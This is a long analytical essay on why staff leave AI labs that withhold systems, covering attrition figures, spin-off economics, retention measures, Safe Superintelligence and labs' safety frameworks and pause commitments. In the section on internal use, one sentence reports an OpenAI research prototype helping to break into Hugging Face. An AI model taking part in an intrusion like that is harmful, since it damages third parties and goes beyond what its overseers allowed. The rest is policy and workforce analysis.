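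Pang left for Meta that July, as Fortune (2025) reported. MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri, But the Talent It's Losing* (2025) puts his pay package at $200 million and names eight other people who left Apple's AI team that year. The core model team had only 50 to 60 members. The Information reported the refusal alongside the departures, but Pang has not said publicly that he left because of it, and $200 million is enough to explain his move. Apple therefore counts only as a possible case of holding back leading to an exit.

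### The twelve cases

| Case | Exit tied to the decision | Leak | Comparable rival within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | None reported | No | Yes, after 6 months |
| GPT-3's weights, 2020 | None reported | No | No |
| LaMDA, 2021 | Yes | No | No, ChatGPT took 18 months |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | None reported | No | Yes, after 4–5 months |
| First Claude, 2022 | None reported | No | Yes, ChatGPT that November |
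| GPT-4, 2022–23 | None reported | No | No |
| LLaMA, 2023 | None reported | Yes, weights | Unclear |
| Text watermark, 2023–24 | None reported | No | No |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | None reported | No | Already available |
| VALL-E 2, 2024 | None reported | No | Already available |
| Apple's models, 2025 | Possible | No | Already available |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None reported | Yes, access | Yes, after 16 days |

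Two entries in the last column are debatable. LLaMA is unclear because ChatGPT was already public when Meta announced LLaMA, and the models people could download that spring were perhaps not as good. Mythos Preview counts because GPT-5.5 matched it on the first tests, but Epoch AI later judged GPT-5.5 clearly worse at developing exploits. Including Google's Imagen would have added another rival launch, but the rival would again have been Stable Diffusion, which is already counted for DALL-E 2.

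The counts give these rates, with 95% intervals calculated by the exact binomial method:

| Outcome | Cases | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 of 12 | 8% | 0.2–38% |
| Leak | 2 of 12 | 17% | 2–48% |
| Rival launch | 4 of 12 | 33% | 10–65% |

The interval covers the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For exits, it runs from almost never to more than a third of the time. Even if one decision in five caused somebody to leave, there would be a 27% chance of finding one exit or none in a sample of twelve decisions.

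Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the cases were independent draws from all decisions to hold back. Six of the twelve are OpenAI's, and several others come from the same rush of launches in 2022 and 2023, when one company's release could lead another to stop holding back. With so few cases, judgement calls also matter a great deal. Counting Apple as an exit would double the observed rate to 17%.

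Rival launches are the most common outcome, at 33% of cases, and that figure probably understates the risk to a developer that is ahead of the field. In three cases the public could already get something similar, so the developer had no lead to lose. Without those three and LLaMA, a rival launched in four of eight cases. The 12-month limit also excludes the most damaging rival launch, which was ChatGPT's in the LaMDA case.

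Both leaks came within about a week of the announcement, and both developers had given other organisations access. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a developer should have its security ready before sharing a system, because it may have no time to learn from small mistakes.

### How many people leave anyway?

AI companies lose staff all the time, whatever they do with their systems. The best public comparison of the main developers is from SignalFire (2025), an investment firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles. It calculated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. If people leave at a steady rate, those figures imply an annual rate of departure. They also imply how likely a team of ten is to lose at least one member within a year:

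| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year | Chance a team of ten loses someone in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 86% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 89% |

A ten-person team will therefore probably lose someone in the year after its project ends, whether the project is shelved or launched. A departure can be attributed to the shelving only if there is testimony linking the two. The figures are rough because they cover all kinds of employees, depend on people updating their profiles, and don't separate Meta's AI researchers from its other staff.

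SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Apple, but gives no newer figures for individual AI developers. If all nine people on MacRumors' list came from Apple's core model team, the team lost 15–18% of its members in about seven months, far above the normal rate for engineers at such companies. Low morale after Federighi's refusal could explain the losses, but Meta's recruitment of team members with enormous offers would explain them equally well.

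Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the company Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

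These ratios do not show directly how likely anyone is to leave, because a fast-growing company has a high ratio even if many people quit. But Zeki also estimated growth. If a company's staff grows by a fraction g in a year and it hires r people for each one who leaves, then the number who leave, as a share of the staff at the start of the year, is:

g / (r − 1)

Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. With those growth rates, the formula gives annual departure rates of about 21% for OpenAI and 7% for Anthropic. These departure rates are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. They are fairly close to the 18% and 11% implied by SignalFire's older data, which also show a higher rate at OpenAI.

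Many of those who leave take their knowledge straight to a competitor. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

### Authors who left after their work came out

Researchers who wrote some of the field's best-known papers left even though their work was published, which suggests that withheld work is not the main reason researchers leave.

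All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Transformer paper eventually left Google, although the company had published the method for anyone to use. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* mentions them in describing how hard it is to keep AI researchers. One of the eight was Shazeer, whose departure does count as an exit over a withheld system.

Meta lost most of the people behind LLaMA. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products* gave an early count: six of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors had left or said they were leaving, as had eight of the 19 on the paper about OPT, Meta's copy of GPT-3. TechRepublic's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* reported that only three of LLaMA's authors remained by 2025. Meta had restricted LLaMA at first, but it published the paper immediately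 and openly released the next version within five months.

DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, brought its developers great recognition, including a shared Nobel Prize for John Jumper. Yet 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have since left DeepMind, and Jumper went to Anthropic in June 2026, as Nolan reports.

LLaMA's authors left much faster than Meta's staff in general. At the rate implied by SignalFire's figures, a group of 14 would have lost about five people in two years, but this group lost 11 in slightly over two years. A successful paper probably speeds up departures by showing competitors whom to hire. However, journalists tend to count a famous paper's authors after several have left, so teams that stayed together are easy to overlook.

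People also leave for reasons unrelated to any particular system. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, said when she left in 2026 that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Counting resignations without considering the reasons people give would wrongly attribute much ordinary turnover to holding back.

### The cases nobody hears about

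Decisions to shelve a system are hardest to find when everyone at the company accepts them, because nobody then has much reason to tell a reporter. A decision that leads two well-known engineers to leave and found a competitor is much easier to find.

Suppose that AI companies shelve 100 projects and that five of these decisions cause an exit. Reporters hear about all five. Of the other 95 projects, only 5% ever become known, which is 4.75 on average. The share of known cases with an exit is then:

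5 / (5 + 0.05 × 95) = 5 / 9.75 ≈ 51%

In this example, shelving a project leads people to leave 5% of the time, but anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that it happens about half the time.

The same reasoning can be run backwards to correct an observed rate. Let k be the chance that a quiet case becomes public, divided by the chance that a case with an exit does. If the true rate is r, the observed rate will be:

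r / (r + (1 − r)k)

Solving for r gives the true rates that would produce one or two exits in twelve known cases:

| Value of k | True rate if 1 of 12 known cases had an exit | True rate if 2 of 12 did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 1 (no bias) | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Nobody has measured k, but there is a hint of bias in the twelve cases. In nine, the developer itself disclosed that it was holding something back, and none has a reported exit. In the other three (LaMDA, the text watermark and Apple's models), outsiders learned the important facts from insiders who spoke to journalists. These three include both the confirmed exit and the possible one. The groups are tiny, and zero exits in nine cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

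The bias could also be weaker than in the example, because some people who leave over a shelved project don't say so. If reporters learned the real reason for only one exit in five, the example's observed rate would fall from 51% to about 17%, still more than three times the true rate.

Companies' own publicity biases the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic has benefited from its reputation for holding back the first Claude, and a company is more likely to describe its restraint when it ended well. If developers mostly announce decisions that their staff support, the known cases will overrepresent contented teams. This may partly explain why the nine disclosed cases look so peaceful.

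Leaks raise a similar problem, because searching specifically for them turns up more cases. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mistral's early model and OpenAI's Sora all leaked but are not among the twelve, and including them would raise the rate from two leaks in 12 cases to five in 15, or 33%. LLaMA is also probably remembered as a case of restraint largely because it leaked, and dropping it from the original twelve would lower the rate to one in 11, or 9%. Undetected thefts would raise the true rate by an unknown amount.

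Research papers could help show whether staff are more likely to leave when a company holds back their system. Developers have published papers on many systems they did not release, including Gopher, Imagen and VALL-E 2, and each paper lists its authors whether or not anyone later quit. A researcher could follow those people for a year and compare them with people who wrote papers on released systems at the same companies. If 25% of the first group and 15% of the second left within the year, the study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because colleagues often leave together. It would also miss systems that companies never described in public, whose builders get neither a launch nor a paper and may be the most likely to leave.

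## How can a lab keep people whose work stays unreleased?

A developer can influence what its staff would gain by leaving and what they would give up. Economists have studied how employees in older industries decide whether to stay or leave, mainly to learn why they leave to found spin-offs.

### Why good projects end up outside the company

*Optimal project rejection and new firm start-ups* (Bruno Cassiman and Masako Ueda, 2006) models why a company would turn down an innovation that could make money. The company can develop the innovation itself, leave it to a start-up or leave it unused. Because it can bring only a few products to market at once, there is value in keeping capacity free for a better idea. Suppose a project would earn $10 million, but there is an even chance that a $30 million project will need the same people next year. Keeping those people free is worth $15 million on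 average, so the company should reject the first project, even though a start-up with no other projects would gladly take it. The model predicts more start-ups when a company produces many innovations or is selective about them.

Leading AI developers produce more innovations than they have the computing power to pursue. In an earlier version of their paper, Cassiman and Ueda put more weight on fit, arguing that start-ups have the advantage in projects that don't suit an established company's business. A chatbot that might undermine search advertising was a poor fit for Google.

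In *When Do Employees Become Entrepreneurs?*, Hellmann (2007) argues that employees who explore new ideas neglect their assigned work. A company that develops every good idea its staff bring rewards this neglect, so it may do better to refuse even profitable ideas outside its main business. Whether employees then start their own companies depends partly on the supply of venture capital and on who owns the intellectual property, though some become entrepreneurs involuntarily. Employees who own the intellectual property may leave to start a company. An AI developer owns its code and weights but not its engineers' know-how.

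Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson studied founders who had left their employers after losing an argument about strategy. Such arguments are hard to explain in economic theory. Klepper and Thompson (2005) write in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* that "disagreements are not possible among rational actors that talk to each other." People who start with the same assumptions and reason perfectly should treat one another's opinions as evidence and revise their own until they agree. Real colleagues often trust their own judgement more than they should, so some disagreements last. In *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2010) built a theory in which these disputes lead employees to resign and found new firms.

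*Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, by Thompson and Chen, describes the closest match to a shelved AI system. They point out that many spin-offs began with an old idea that the parent company was abandoning, rather than a new one. In their model, a team of managers using one technology considers switching to another of unknown value. Those who disagree strongly enough with their colleagues leave and carry on with the technology they prefer.

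The longest record, in Klepper's *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit* (2007), covers every company that entered the American car industry from 1895 to 1966. Klepper traced the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early firms and the spin-offs that followed. By one count, spin-offs made up 18% of new car makers between 1895 and 1969.

Ganco (2013) gives the example of John Birkner and H. T. Chua, who founded QuickLogic in 1988 to exploit a type of programmable chip they had invented at Monolithic Memories. Monolithic Memories had sold the chips for years rather than shelving them, and AMD, a larger company, had taken it over in 1987. Ganco also cites research suggesting that technologically advanced firms produce more entrepreneurs, so a leading AI developer should expect some spin-offs whether or not it releases its systems.

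Economists developed these theories for companies that reject an idea because it would not be profitable enough. A spin-off is often good then, because somebody gets to use the idea. A company short of capacity could even help the team set up a new firm and keep a stake in it. But if a company withholds a system because it is dangerous, a spin-off that launches the same system undoes that decision.

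### When does a person leave?

These theories suggest a simple condition. A person leaves if:

p × V − C > W + S

Here p is the chance of success outside the company, V is what success would be worth to that person, and C is the cost of leaving. W is the pay for staying, and S is the expected value of everything else about staying, including the chance that the company will release the system after all. V and S include satisfaction and reputation as well as money, so nobody can measure them exactly.

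In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company has shelved an engineer's system and she is deciding whether to leave for a start-up. She thinks the start-up has a 10% chance of success, and success would be worth $60 million to her. Leaving would cost her $1 million, so it is worth $5 million overall (10% of $60 million, minus $1 million). If she stayed, she would earn $3 million over the same period. She puts the chance of a release at 20% and would value it at $5 million, so S is $1 million. Staying is therefore worth $4 million ($3 million plus S), which is less than leaving is worth, so she leaves.

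The table shows how various measures might change her decision, one at a time, in millions of dollars:

| Measure | Assumed effect | Leaving | Staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.0 | 4.0 | Leaves |
| Higher pay | W rises from 3 to 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Stays |
| One-year non-compete | p falls from 10% to 7% | 3.2 | 4.0 | Stays |
| Publication | S rises from 1 to 1.5, but p rises to 11% | 5.6 | 4.5 | Leaves |
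| Internal use | S rises from 1 to 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | Stays |
| Restricted access for partners | The chance of general release rises to 50%, so S rises to 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Stays |
| Hiring someone who shares the reason for restraint | V is 40 instead of 60 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Stays |
| Need-to-know limits | p falls to 8%, but S falls to 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | Leaves |

The decisions in the last column depend entirely on the invented figures, but the direction of each effect is more reliable. Two of the measures each have one effect that encourages the engineer to stay and another that encourages her to leave. Publication makes staying more rewarding but also makes her better known to investors. Need-to-know limits leave her with less to take to a start-up but make her job less pleasant.

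Without any of these measures, she would leave if she thought the chance of success was above about 8.3%. The decision depends on her own estimate, and her manager may disagree with it, as in the disagreements Klepper and Thompson studied. A manager who puts the chance at 5% may be surprised when she resigns. An engineer with a signed offer from a competitor has much less to guess, because p is close to 1 and V is mostly the pay offered.

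### Pay and vesting

Developers usually pay senior researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. C includes the shares they would lose by leaving, and W includes new grants for those who stay.

Vesting doesn't keep people who feel strongly enough. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, and Daniel Kokotajlo put his OpenAI shares at risk. Both left because they wanted more caution, but an engineer who is desperate to see a chatbot launched might be just as hard to keep with money. Pay should work better on undecided people, though a competitor can outbid the lab for them.

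A company has to pay everyone it wants to keep, even though a competitor may need to hire only one of them. Giving 50 researchers an extra $1.5 million each would cost $75 million, with no sales from the unreleased product to offset it. That is less than 3% of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid in the deal that brought Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas back. If higher pay could have kept them at Google in 2021, it would have cost far less than that deal.

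But the 2024 payment also raised what everyone else could expect to gain by leaving, so a company that buys back people whose project it shelved may have to spend more to keep the next team.

How a company awards pay may matter as much as the amount. If an engineer's bonus depends on a launch, shelving her project cuts her pay when she already has reason to be annoyed. The company could instead reward finishing the system, measuring its dangers or building a safeguard, so that a decision to wait doesn't reduce her bonus. Shares are harder to protect, because their value depends partly on what the company sells.

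### Non-competes and paid notice periods

A non-compete term bars a former employee from working for a rival, or founding one, for a set time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids such terms in almost all employment contracts. In Britain, courts can enforce them if they go no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest.

Google DeepMind has reportedly used this difference. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones, during which they might receive full pay without working. A former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft wrote publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him every week in despair about how to escape these terms.

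The best evidence on whether non-competes keep inventors from leaving comes from Michigan, which began allowing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less than they otherwise would have. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow specialities, which many AI researchers have, but an 8% reduction would still not prevent most departures.

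A non-compete may do more to make employees' knowledge outdated than to keep them from leaving. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the test, so an engineer who waits out a one-year non-compete may find that models as good as the one she worked on are already public. If the developer only wants time to prepare defences, a delay of that length could be enough.

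Non-competes also restrict people who think their employer is reckless. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, which a year-long non-compete would have prevented. If researchers can't easily move to a more cautious company, their managers have less reason to listen when they threaten to leave. Those who stay only because of their contracts may do as little work as possible until they can leave.

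### Publication and the limits at DeepMind

Publishing a paper gives researchers public credit for work that users may never see. Many scientists value this credit enough to accept lower pay. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received after their postdoctoral research. Employers that let their scientists publish tended to offer the same person less money than other employers did.

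DeepMind relied heavily on offering academics large computing resources, years to work on hard problems and the chance to publish in leading journals before it merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, in April 2023. It sold very little directly to the public, although Google used some of its research in products. DeepMind eventually published a long technical paper even on Gopher, a language model it kept closed.

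This seems to have worked reasonably well, since at the end of that period DeepMind was still hiring many more researchers and engineers than it lost. But most of DeepMind's researchers had chosen a research laboratory over a product company. Papers more easily satisfy people who want to publish than people like Shazeer and De Freitas, who wanted the public to use their chatbot.

DeepMind later weakened its side of the exchange. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that the company had begun vetting papers more strictly. It delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former staff said the company was especially reluctant to share methods that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look bad.

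The new rules hurt morale among at least some researchers. One former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish is a career killer for a researcher. Another said they had not signed up for this. A person close to DeepMind replied that the changes were meant to help researchers, who had been frustrated at spending time on papers the company would never approve. The person added that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

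Nobody has published a count of people who left over these publication limits. Since 2023, DeepMind has hired far fewer people for each one it loses, but the limits are only one possible cause. Over the same period, DeepMind merged with Google Brain, competitors offered much more money, and many DeepMind staff objected to Google's military contract. Most of the departures might have happened under the old rules too.

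The details of the rules probably affect how much resentment they cause. A researcher whose paper is delayed six months loses some credit if a competitor publishes first, but she knows when the delay will end. Having to convince several managers, with no clear standard, is more like the repeated reviews that blocked LaMDA. But DeepMind's defender had a point about wasted effort. If a company will never approve a paper, researchers are better off knowing before they write it.

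Publishing research can also hurt a company that wants to hold a system back, because it shows competitors whom to hire and can help them build the system. A developer can give competitors less help by reporting what the system can do but not how it was trained, as Anthropic largely did with Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers still get recognition, though specialists may be less impressed by results they can't reproduce.

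### Internal use and outside partners

If a lab lets employees use a withheld system in their own work, the people who built it still have colleagues as users. They can see what the system does well, fix its faults and benefit from it themselves, as Anthropic's staff could with Mythos Preview.

The benefit of internal use depends on the kind of system. Nearly everyone at an AI company can use a coding model, but few may need a voice copier or an image generator. Internal use also shows more employees how valuable the system is, which could tempt some to leave and build a similar one. And a developer can't offer internal use when the system is dangerous inside the company, as OpenAI decided after one of its research prototypes helped to break into Hugging Face.

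Giving outside partners access to a model offers staff something closer to a launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) announced a limited preview of three models and said the company planned to make them generally available. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the preview to "trusted partners" while the government assessed what the models could do. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. An engineer has little reason to resign over such a short wait, particularly when customers are already using her work and her employer has said that a launch is coming.

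Giving partners access is less likely to keep staff during a longer restriction, because it can start to look like a substitute for a launch instead of a step towards one. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA before they asked for a public demo. Agreeing to the first request might have kept them for a while, but it wouldn't have given them a consumer product. Each new partner also raises the chance of a leak, so adding partners purely for morale makes little sense.

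### Hiring people who agree

A developer can also try to hire people who would accept a decision to hold back. They get less satisfaction from launching the same system elsewhere, which lowers V, and may get some from the restraint itself, which raises S. Anthropic's interview question about its shares becoming worthless is one way to look for such people.

Past choices are probably better evidence than interview answers of whether a candidate would accept a decision not to release their work, because someone who wants the job can guess the right answer. Somebody who has turned down a better-paid job, or left one over safety, has shown what they are willing to give up. Asking about specific cases might also help, since a candidate who would shelve a model that helps with bioweapons may see no reason to shelve one that sometimes gives offensive answers.

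Staff who agree with the company when hired may change their minds as they see new evidence, and even people who share the same general fears can disagree about a particular system. People chosen for their caution are also the most likely to leave if the company later releases something they think is dangerous. A company that hires this way therefore loses some freedom to change its mind in either direction.

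There may also be nobody to argue for release once the reason for waiting has gone. The OpenAI employees who doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous turned out to be mostly right, and a team without them might have waited longer for no benefit. Labs would do better to hire people who accept a decision to wait even when they would have launched.

### Keeping secrets from colleagues

Under need-to-know rules, employees learn only what their own work requires. OpenAI adopted a similar policy while developing its reasoning model o1, according to a 2025 Financial Times report. Staff had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in shared areas of the office.

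One departure does less damage if nobody knows everything about a system. Suppose rebuilding the system elsewhere requires four kinds of knowledge, each held by a different person, and each person has a 20% chance of leaving within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four leave is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, compared with 20% if one person knew everything. In practice, the risk is somewhere between these figures because colleagues often leave together.

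Restricting information inside a lab makes work slower and less pleasant. Engineers can't ask the colleague who has already solved their problem, and they may learn about their own company's plans from a journalist. People left out of a project may conclude that their managers don't trust them. Secrecy reduces leaks, but it also prevents safety researchers from warning anyone about systems they don't know exist.

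Klepper and Thompson's work also suggests that if rational people reach agreement by talking, preventing them from talking should make their disagreements last longer. An engineer who can't see the test results behind her managers' decision to shelve a system has only her own opinion of it, which is likely to be favourable. A developer that wants to keep her should limit who knows how to rebuild the system but explain to everyone who built it why it is dangerous. Anthropic did roughly this publicly in its long report on Mythos Preview.

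A lab needs to explain a decision not to release in more detail than Google gave the team behind its chatbot. A list of failed tests would have let the team dispute the results, fix the faults or change their minds.

### Safe Superintelligence

Most developers have to persuade staff to accept that some work will stay unreleased. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with that as the starting point. Their founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", with no product cycles to distract the team. Sutskever said the company would build no products along the way, as GZERO Media reported in *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

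The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) wanted a small team devoted to building safe superintelligence "and nothing else", so anyone who joined knew not to expect a launch soon. As far as the public knows, SSI has never had a finished system to withhold. Its experience can therefore show whether a company can hire people for years of unreleased research, but not how they would react if it withheld a working system.

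SSI has offered its researchers little public credit either. By July 2026 it had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It could still offer shares, Sutskever's reputation and a great deal of computing power per researcher. It had raised more than $7 billion by then, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its staff at just over 50 that August, which works out to about $140 million per employee.

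Sutskever has argued that a company without products can spend more of its money on research. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that competitors devote much of their computing power to serving customers and much of their staff's time to sales and product features. Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised only $3 billion by then, and Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI spread its spending over many more projects. A researcher choosing between the two companies may care more about the share of computing power she would control than about the total.

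Gross, the company's chief executive, left after a year, on 29 June 2025, and joined Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive, and Levy became president. SSI (2025) told staff and investors that Gross's time there had been "winding down" and that the company had turned down interest from potential buyers.

Sutskever later told Patel that SSI had been raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta offered to buy it. He refused, "but my former cofounder in some sense said yes." Sutskever said that Gross gained a lot of money he could use soon and was the only person from SSI to join Meta.

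If that account is right, Gross left because of an offer, and there is no sign that he was frustrated at having nothing to launch. But the two reasons are connected, because SSI had no products or revenue. Its shares were worth a great deal on paper, but their value depended on investors' faith in its research, and Meta could offer something more certain. Sutskever had good reason to prefer this explanation to the one Patel raised, that people don't usually leave a company making major breakthroughs.

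Sutskever's remark covers only departures to Meta, so other employees may have gone elsewhere. With 50 staff, SSI would lose five to ten people a year at the rates implied for Anthropic and Meta, and few outsiders would notice. The online encyclopaedia entry *Safe Superintelligence Inc* lists 50 staff in July 2025. If that is right, SSI barely grew in the following year, but the figures don't show whether the same people were still there.

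Investors have continued to back the arrangement. In July 2026, Nvidia announced a substantial investment in SSI after getting "rare access" to its research (Nvidia, 2026). Globes puts the investment at about $5 billion, though neither company gave a figure. The deal would let SSI use about ten times as much computing power. It gave SSI's researchers some recognition for work they couldn't publish, and the added computing power would let them test their ideas at a larger scale.

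Sutskever has become less sure about releasing nothing. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe." He saw the benefit of avoiding what he called the rat race, in which competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought progress might take longer than he had hoped, and he had come to think that people can't understand powerful AI until they see it. He now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and said this might affect SSI's plans.

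Patel also argued for release, saying that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them. He doubted that engineers could make AI safe just by thinking about it. Sutskever replied that even the original plan would have involved a gradual release, and that the question was how capable the first system should be.

Public statements about SSI's plans have since conflicted. In its July announcement, Nvidia still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". In late August, Globes reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said the company intended to launch its first language model by early the following week. No public launch seems to have followed. The forecaster FutureSearch had estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release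 or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it would still have made nothing public by the end of 2028.

If SSI releases an ordinary language model first, it will have dropped its original condition without a leak or a walkout forcing it to. Either a change of mind by Sutskever or pressure from investors would be enough to explain the decision. The release might give employees who joined to avoid product cycles a reason to leave, though it would also encourage those tired of waiting to stay.

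## Do commitments, boards and industry rules make restraint last?

Safe Superintelligence can drop its plan to release nothing whenever its leaders or investors lose patience. Other developers have tried to make restraint harder to abandon by publishing their conditions for release in advance, giving independent people power over management, or asking governments to bind competitors too.

### How a safety framework works

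A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the tests and safeguards it requires before training, using or releasing a model. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The policy sorted models into safety levels based on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to repeat its tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. If a model reached a higher level before the matching safeguards were ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause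 training" of more powerful models.

Such a policy could prevent some of the trouble Google had with LaMDA. Google never told the chatbot's builders what score would be good enough, whereas a framework gives engineers a target. It also commits managers before they know which product they will have to delay and how much money it would have made.

Some of Anthropic's staff apparently saw the policy as a real constraint. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* mentions a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, Anthropic could always rewrite its policy.

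In May 2024, 16 companies made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. There was no penalty for breaking the promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024 the company added a broader exception, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In May 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed that model's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, who include some of the employees best placed to leak the weights.

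A much larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in its original form. Perrigo described the new terms in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026):

| | 2023 policy | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training of more powerful models | Delay development if leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
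| What Anthropic commits to do alone | Everything the policy requires | What it thinks one company can achieve, with the rest as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Main check on the company | Tests tied to fixed safety levels | Published safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Perrigo that the company would not help anyone by stopping while competitors raced ahead. Dario Amodei had made much the same argument about the first Claude. The new policy is also more candid than a promise that Anthropic no longer expected to keep.

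But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic was worth about $380 billion when it changed the policy, almost a hundred times its value when it wrote the policy. As far as the public knows, staff who had joined because of the original promise had no say in its removal. Competitors learned that a written commitment from the industry's most cautious large developer could last less than two and a half years.

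The new condition also limits how long a delay can last. If Anthropic holds back only while it is ahead, it has no reason to wait once a competitor catches up. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, so a delay justified by that lead could have lasted about four months. That might be long enough to repair some software, but probably not to solve a hard research problem such as how to trust a model's written reasoning.

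### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025. The revised version sets thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, and improve AI. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

The revised framework lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to keep its standard more protective than the rival's.

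The reasoning is sound when the rival's system is just as capable and just as easy to get, because a criminal who can already use one dangerous model gains little from a second. But the second model may be cheaper, more reliable or available to many more people, and OpenAI alone decides whether the difference matters.

If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Suppose a company has five competitors, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so the company could have grounds to relax its rules fairly soon. OpenAI's extra conditions make relaxing the rules less automatic, and the duty to announce a change at least gives staff and outsiders a chance to object.

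### Has a framework ever stopped a release?

No public case clearly shows a safety framework stopping a release that the developer otherwise wanted. The closest is OpenAI's 2025 delay of its model with downloadable weights. During its safety work, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of its framework's "High" threshold. The framework gave the company a reason to run the test and a standard for judging the result. If the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have had trouble meeting its own requirements, since users can strip the safeguards from weights they have downloaded.

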